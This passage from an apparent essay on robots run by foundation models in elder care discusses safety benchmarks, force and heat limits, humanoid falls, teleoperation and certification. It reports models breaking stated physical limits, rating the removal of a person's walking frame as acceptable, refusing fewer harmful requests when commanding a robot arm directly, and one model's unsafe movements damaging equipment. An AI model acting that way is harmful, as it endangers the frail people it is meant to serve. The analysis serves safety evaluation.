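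| 287 videos | Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 164 images | Point only to things the robot could handle within its stated limits | Broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models were much better at noticing danger than at predicting how an action would affect it, which matters for a care robot because it acts all day. Only 41 of the 319 proposed actions made an injury more likely, so even the 74% figure gives little idea of how often a model would recognize that it was about to do harm. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally scored lower than the large ones.

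The researchers also dropped scenes on which their human judges disagreed. This makes the scoring fair but removes the cases that matter most in care. People who watch a woman with dementia stiffen in a sling may well disagree about whether she is in pain, frightened or refusing. Because the scenes come from emergency departments, they probably also include few of the skin tears and bruises that a nurse treats in the resident's room.

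Some of these weaknesses were easy to reduce. After Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 more examples of images and limits, it broke the limits less often than any other model they tested.

### Newer scores, and what they leave open

By July 2026 models had improved a great deal. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a post on a software company's blog, gives these figures from Google's charts:

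| Test | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | Claude Opus 5 | GPT 5.6 Sol | Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 95.9% | 91.4% | 97.9% |
| Detecting a person within one metre | 51.1% | 77.1% | 83.4% | 93.0% |

Models have therefore nearly solved the problem of handling stated limits on tests like these, although every model failed at this in 2025. They are still much less reliable at detecting people. If a robot had to judge 50 times a day whether someone was within a metre, and a home were as difficult as the test, an accuracy of 93% would mean three or four wrong answers a day. Some would be false alarms, but none of these scores comes near the reliability required of a force limit at performance level d, which may fail dangerously no more than once in a million hours.

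Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a page about the previous generation, says that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It recommends several layers of protection because any one of them may have gaps. The model card for the new planner, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, and gives healthcare as its first example. The ban covers any area where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, which surely includes lifting a frail person at home.

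The proximity test also checks for the wrong behavior for physical assistance. Hansen and Xu report that the planner halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes only once the area is clear. A feeding robot that did this could not feed anyone. Makers of physical assistance robots need a test of whether a model can distinguish wanted from unwanted touch.

A third ASIMOV benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure, as a carer would expect a new colleague to do. Google's launch posts give no scores for it.

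Tests that use written questions may also overstate how safely a model will control a robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a simulation study in which seven leading models refused 73% of harmful requests in text conversation, but only 25% when they wrote programs for the robot and 18% to 19% when they commanded the arm's positions directly. The paper also mentions an evaluation in which a leading model controlled a real arm directly. Researchers halted the tests after the model's unsafe movements damaged the equipment.

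### The walking frame in the corner

A robot can seriously harm a person without touching them. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots whether various robot tasks, some harmful and some impossible, were acceptable and feasible. In one set of results, the only harmful task that all four rated acceptable was taking away a person's mobility aid without permission. People who rely on such aids compare losing one to a broken leg, according to The Robot Report. The models also rated some impossible tasks as feasible. Hundt told The Robot Report that every model failed the team's tests.

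The models may have missed the harm because the task, moving an object into a corner, sounds like tidying. Parada lists cleaning up a cluttered room among the jobs a humanoid can now do, and a walking frame beside a bed could easily look like clutter. If the robot moves the frame to the far wall, the resident may get up at night, reach for it and fall, even though the robot stayed within every force limit.

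The study is weak evidence about today's models because it tested chatbots available in December 2023, each prompt in that set ran only once, and no robot moved. Current models may well refuse, but a maker shouldn't assume so when checking is easy. The check should use photographs of real bedrooms and include ordinary requests such as "clear the floor" as well as openly harmful ones. If the frame carried an electronic tag, a fixed rule could also stop the robot from leaving it out of its owner's reach, whatever the plan.

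Older people have tried robots with language models, mostly in roles that involve less physical contact. In *VoicePilot* (2024), 11 older adults at an independent living facility used a language model to give spoken instructions to a feeding robot. Blavette et al. (2025) studied a conversational robot in hospital geriatric care, where interactions went better after the team added a language model, though other differences between the groups may have contributed. Both studies are encouraging about spoken interaction, but neither tested whether a model can choose how to move against an older person's skin, and the major benchmarks don't test this either.

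### A cup of hot tea

Judging a scene and limiting a force are separate abilities, and a robot can have one without the other. Suppose a woman whose hands shake asks for tea. The robot should notice that the tea is too hot and that she may spill it, so it should let it cool and use a cup with a lid. It should also bring the cup to her gently. (The case and its numbers are an illustration.)

| | Gentle contact | Hard contact |
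|---|---|---|
| **Sound judgement** | The tea has cooled, and the cup touches her lip with 0.4 newtons | The tea has cooled, but the arm drives the rim into her lip with 60 newtons |
| **Poor judgement** | The cup touches her lip with 0.4 newtons and the tea is at 80 °C | The robot scalds her and cuts her lip |

A model that answered every ASIMOV question correctly could still produce the hard contact in the top row, because none of the questions measures force. A laboratory that measured only force would pass the robot that scalds the person, because the robot's safety margin is 0.6 with a limit of 1 newton. Pagliarani and colleagues, who proposed that margin, say that heat, clamping and sharp objects need their own criteria.

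One way to combine such criteria is to give each its own margin and judge the robot by the worst:

$$\rho = \min(\rho_{\text{force}},\ \rho_{\text{heat}},\ \dots) \ge 0$$

If the hottest permitted drink is 50 °C, tea at 80 °C has a heat margin of 1 − 80/50, or −0.6, and the robot fails however gently it serves the tea. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) scores vision-language-action models on much the same principle. It records everything the robot did during a task and counts the attempt as safe only if every applicable condition held, including a limit on how hard a held object may press on furniture. However, its simulated rooms contain no people, and it doesn't yet cover the main ways tea can hurt someone, which involve closeness to a person, heat damage and real spills.

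Timing is also a problem. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 found the right moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee pours at 40 millilitres a second, that error means about 38 millilitres too much or too little, and the excess is enough to overfill a cup. Utomo adds that the planner's streaming service accepts only one picture a second. A hand that jerks towards the cup may reach it before the next picture arrives.

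Simple sensors could deal with much of this. A thermometer in the gripper can block any drink above 50 °C, and a scale under the cup can end the pour. Neither depends on the model recognising steam. But these sensors can't detect that a woman who has had a stroke must drink only thickened liquids. Someone has to enter that rule for her, and the robot has to apply it even when she or a visitor asks for ordinary tea.

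### Robots that fall when the power goes

The emergency stop, the last protection on most machines, is a hazard on a two-legged humanoid. The robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. An arm on a wheelchair, by contrast, can cut power to its motors and lock its brakes.

A rough calculation shows how large a hazard. Treat the robot as a stiff, uniform pole of length $L$ and mass $m$ that tips over at its feet. Its centre of mass drops by half its length, and the energy goes into rotation:

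$$mg\frac{L}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{3}mL^2\right)\omega^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\text{head}} = \omega L = \sqrt{3gL}$$

When a robot 1.7 metres tall falls over, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres a second. It would hit someone beside it earlier in the fall, but even at a lean of 45 degrees the head is moving at nearly 4 metres a second. Under the industrial formula for a blunt blow to the chest, the limit for a 20 kg robot was about 0.5 metres a second. A lighter robot of the same height falls just as fast but with less energy, roughly 250 joules at 30 kg compared with 580 at 70 kg. Reducing a humanoid's weight therefore helps, but not enough to make a fall onto a frail person acceptable.

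A real humanoid has knees and hips, so its makers can program it to crouch or sit before the power goes off. This requires working motors and balance sensors, and it takes time. In the pole model, a small lean more than doubles in half a second, the time the feeding arm's watchdog waits before stopping the arm.

Holding a person makes balance harder still. If a 70 kg robot holds a 50 kg woman half a metre in front of it, their combined centre of mass is about 21 centimetres further forward than the robot's own. That is beyond the toes of a human-sized foot, so the robot must lean back to avoid falling. If she slides or twists, it must adjust at once. If it loses power, it may fall on her. For lifting, a humanoid upper body on a heavy wheeled base seems much better than one on legs, unless legs have some other important advantage.

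Yang and colleagues mention a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control and damaged equipment during a test in July 2025. In a nursing home, a similar loss of control could injure people.

Standards for robots that need active control to stay upright are at an early stage. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, list one, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft. Its scope is industrial, so it will mostly concern workers who can step away. In 2025 a study group of the engineering association IEEE, which looked at humanoids more broadly, identified three areas that need standards: how to classify humanoids, how to measure their stability and how they should interact with people. A shared measure of stability would let a buyer in care ask how hard a resident can lean on the robot before it falls. The closest existing standard for homes is ISO 13482.

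### What makers of home robots say

Pagliarani and colleagues name Tesla, Figure, Sunday Robotics and 1X among the companies developing robots for places where people live or work. Eide and Holt report that 1X is already shipping NEO, its two-legged home robot. For safety, 1X relies largely on making NEO light and soft. The robot weighs about 30 kg, and cables replace stiff gears in its limbs. This is inherently safe design, which ISO 13482 ranks first among safety measures, and it should reduce injuries from bumps. But Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a robot that looks compliant can still do harm through speed, gravity, a hard edge or an aggressive controller. A soft appearance may also encourage people to lean on the robot.

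When 1X opened orders in October 2025, it said that its staff could control NEO remotely, with the owner's approval, for chores the robot hadn't learned. In Google's tests, according to Utomo, the ER 2 planner scored 74.0% when it directed a person operating the robot remotely and 60.0% when it directed an action model on a real robot, which suggests how much human judgement can help. The person presumably filled in whatever the instructions left out.

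A remote operator is less help once the robot is touching someone. AIREC's remote operator, for example, couldn't react fast enough when a mannequin slipped. If the connection adds a delay of a fifth of a second, an arm moving at half a metre a second travels ten centimetres before the operator's correction arrives. The operator may also feel little or nothing of the contact. A robot that depends on an operator also needs a fallback for a lost connection, including while it is holding a person.

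Teleoperation can make safety records misleading too. Suppose a company reports 10,000 hours in homes without an injury, but people controlled the robots remotely for 9,000 of them. If all 10,000 hours counted, we could be 95% confident that the robots cause less than about one injury per 3,300 hours. But the robots operated on their own for only 1,000 hours, so the limit for autonomous operation is about one injury per 330 hours. Makers should publish the two totals separately and say who was in control during each incident.

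Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the home-robot company Figure, sued the company in November 2025. According to Yang and colleagues, he alleged that its humanoids could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says that Figure dismissed him after he raised safety concerns. Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false. The allegations are unproven, and the lawsuit is not evidence that a robot has hurt anyone.

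Even if the number is right, strength alone wouldn't show that the robots are unsafe, because a machine has to push up with about 490 newtons to lift a 50 kg adult. The risk depends on which safety function keeps the arm from hitting someone at full speed, and how often that function fails. Figure, or any other maker, could answer much of the accusation by publishing impact measurements from an independent laboratory.

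### Which methods of assurance carry over

| Method | Use for a robot run by a foundation model |
|---|---|
| Fixed limits on force, speed and temperature | Still work, provided that no model can change them |
| Runtime monitor | Still works, provided that it has its own sensors and doesn't rely on the model's account of the scene |
| Fallback when a fault occurs | Still needed, but a balancing robot can't simply cut its power |
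| Step-by-step hazard analysis | Works for a named task with a known sequence, not for open instructions |
| Exhaustive testing | Not possible |
| Frozen specification | Possible only if the maker controls every model the robot uses |

Limits and monitors also work on robots run by foundation models because they act on the movement itself. A force limit stops an arm at 1 newton whether the movement came from a programmer, a small policy or a huge model. As with safety filters, somebody still has to know the right limit for the person. A general robot also needs a far higher limit for lifting than for feeding. If the planner determines which task is under way, a planning mistake can select the wrong limit. A physical switch would be safer. For example, the arm's controller could identify a fork by its handle and cap the force at 1 newton while the robot holds it.

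A frozen specification is harder to keep than it used to be, because makers who build on another company's model don't decide when it changes. Utomo reports that Google launched ER 1.6 in April 2026 and planned to shut it down on 31 August, a month after releasing its successor. In those four months, a maker with 100 lifting robots, each making six transfers a day, would complete about 72,000 transfers. That is about a quarter of the 300,000 harmless transfers needed to support a claim of one serious harm in 100,000. Google's terms rule out this use, so the example only illustrates how little time a maker might have to gather evidence. Running a model on the robot itself, as Google's On-Device 2 allows, at least lets the maker decide when to replace it.

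Nobody can approve everything such a robot might do, so another approach is to approve one task at a time. Eide and Holt, who work for a company that wants to run such a scheme, propose separate permission for each robot, task and site. A robot that physically assists people would always need live supervision. A robot that learns on site would be allowed less independence, and a good record in a care home wouldn't count towards permission for a private house. These rules are sensible because they limit a robot's freedom according to the harm it could do.

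Eide and Holt's evidence is less convincing. They claim that ASIMOV shows leading models failing cases such as a resident who asks a robot for insulin, with violation rates above 30%. Those rates come from models pointing at objects in pictures, and by the time they published in September 2026, newer models scored far better on following safety instructions. Their thresholds are also low. For moderate independence without physical assistance, they suggest 400 supervised hours with at most one intervention. Even 400 hours with no interventions would show, at 95% confidence, only that the true rate is no more than about three times the permitted rate. Showing that it is no higher than the permitted rate would take about 1,200 hours with no interventions. They say that the thresholds are proposals, not tested values.

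### One robot for everything, or several devices

People who need care rarely need help with only one thing. A man who can't feed himself probably can't pick up his phone or pull up a blanket either, and he has no room for six machines. A general-purpose robot could do all of these tasks, and carers would have to learn only one device. Its broad knowledge might also protect him. The leading models in Jindal and colleagues' tests usually recognised dangers such as a pill in a child's mouth, which a feeding arm can't do. Parada reports that Google's on-device model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples, so improvements could reach cheap hardware quickly.

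The first argument for specialised devices is that their motors can be weaker. A feeding arm can be too weak to hurt anyone badly, even if all its software fails. A robot that also lifts people must be strong enough to lift them, and it is still that strong when it feeds someone. Its force limit is then the main protection, whereas for the feeding arm it is one of several. Specialised devices can also have shapes that suit the job, such as a sling or a soft spoon, and their makers can write down who may use them and for what.

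General robots are still unreliable at ordinary handling. In Google's own tests, as Utomo lists them, Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. A humanoid picked things up from a table in 68.4% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%. Google deserves credit for publishing these numbers, which few competitors do. A failed attempt usually means a dropped object, not an injury, and success rates will probably rise fast. But The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* seems right that such machines are far from ready for the home, and handling a person is harder than handling objects like these.

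Harmless lifts don't show that even a very capable general robot can safely cut toenails. Robots in 1,000 homes could make 300,000 lifts in 50 days, but they would need nearly six years to do a weekly task that many times. The robot's maker would therefore have the least evidence about the rarer jobs, which make a general robot worth having. Simulated practice can shorten the wait only if the simulation models toes realistically.

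A mixed arrangement looks most defensible at present. A general model can hold the conversation, fetch things and adjust a specialised device within fixed ranges, as the language model in *FEAST* did. The device that touches the person keeps its weak motors and its own monitor. The safety case must still cover the general robot, even if it never touches anyone, because it might fill the feeding arm's plate with food that the user can't swallow, and the arm would deliver that food even when working correctly. Someone who knows the user's diet would have to check the plate.
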